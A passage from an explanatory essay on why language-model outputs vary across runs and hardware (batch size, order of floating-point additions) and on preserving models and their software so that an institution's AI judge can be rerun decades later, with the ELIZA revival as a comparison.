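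Thinking Machines traced the differences mainly to the number of requests the server was handling at once, which affected the order of the additions. When its engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, their improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar success with another engine, where one test had produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials.

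Factors other than the number of requests can also change the text. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that four runs of the same method produced two different texts, even though the model received one request at a time on an Nvidia H100 processor. The texts became identical when the researchers turned off the default software for one part of the calculation.

Both Queens and New York City are correct, so many of these differences may not matter. But an institution would run a judge only for hard cases, where the model might give "allow" and "forbid" almost equal probabilities. A tiny rounding difference could then reverse the verdict. Early differences can also grow, since the model bases each new token on the text so far. According to *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), changing the type and number of processors and how many requests they handled together altered the DeepSeek model's accuracy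 by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens.

Fixing the order of additions makes a model's output repeatable on one system, but Thinking Machines notes that a different processor or software version may still give a different result. To reproduce the old answers exactly, a future engineer would have to imitate the old processor's arithmetic, including the order in which each instruction added numbers.

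### Restarting a model decades later

The software around a model may be harder to preserve than the weights. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, and the developers of 44 had not changed the main version for six months. They also examined 6,098 GitHub repositories from research in which people ran open models on their own computers, and only about 63% specified the other software that the code needed. They ask people to record the engine and its version, the exact model file, the processor, the decoding settings and the chat template, and an archive would need to record much the same things.

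Researchers have already revived a much older AI program, ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. They found a printout of nearly all its code among his papers in the university's archives, and by January 2025 they had it running on an emulated IBM 7094, the type of computer it was written for. They could fill the gaps because a programmer can read ELIZA's code and work out what a missing part should do. Nobody could replace a missing block of a neural network's weights by reading the rest.

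An archive could freeze a model with all its software, or keep moving the model to newer systems and comparing new results with old ones, as the physicists at DESY did with their programs. To make that comparison, an institution could store a judge's verdicts on a thousand cases, along with the briefings, and repeat the cases after each move. If the judge read the same briefing and approved a plan it had always rejected, the engineers would know that the move had changed something. But they could not use the stored verdicts to check whether the briefing on the altered trout was fair.
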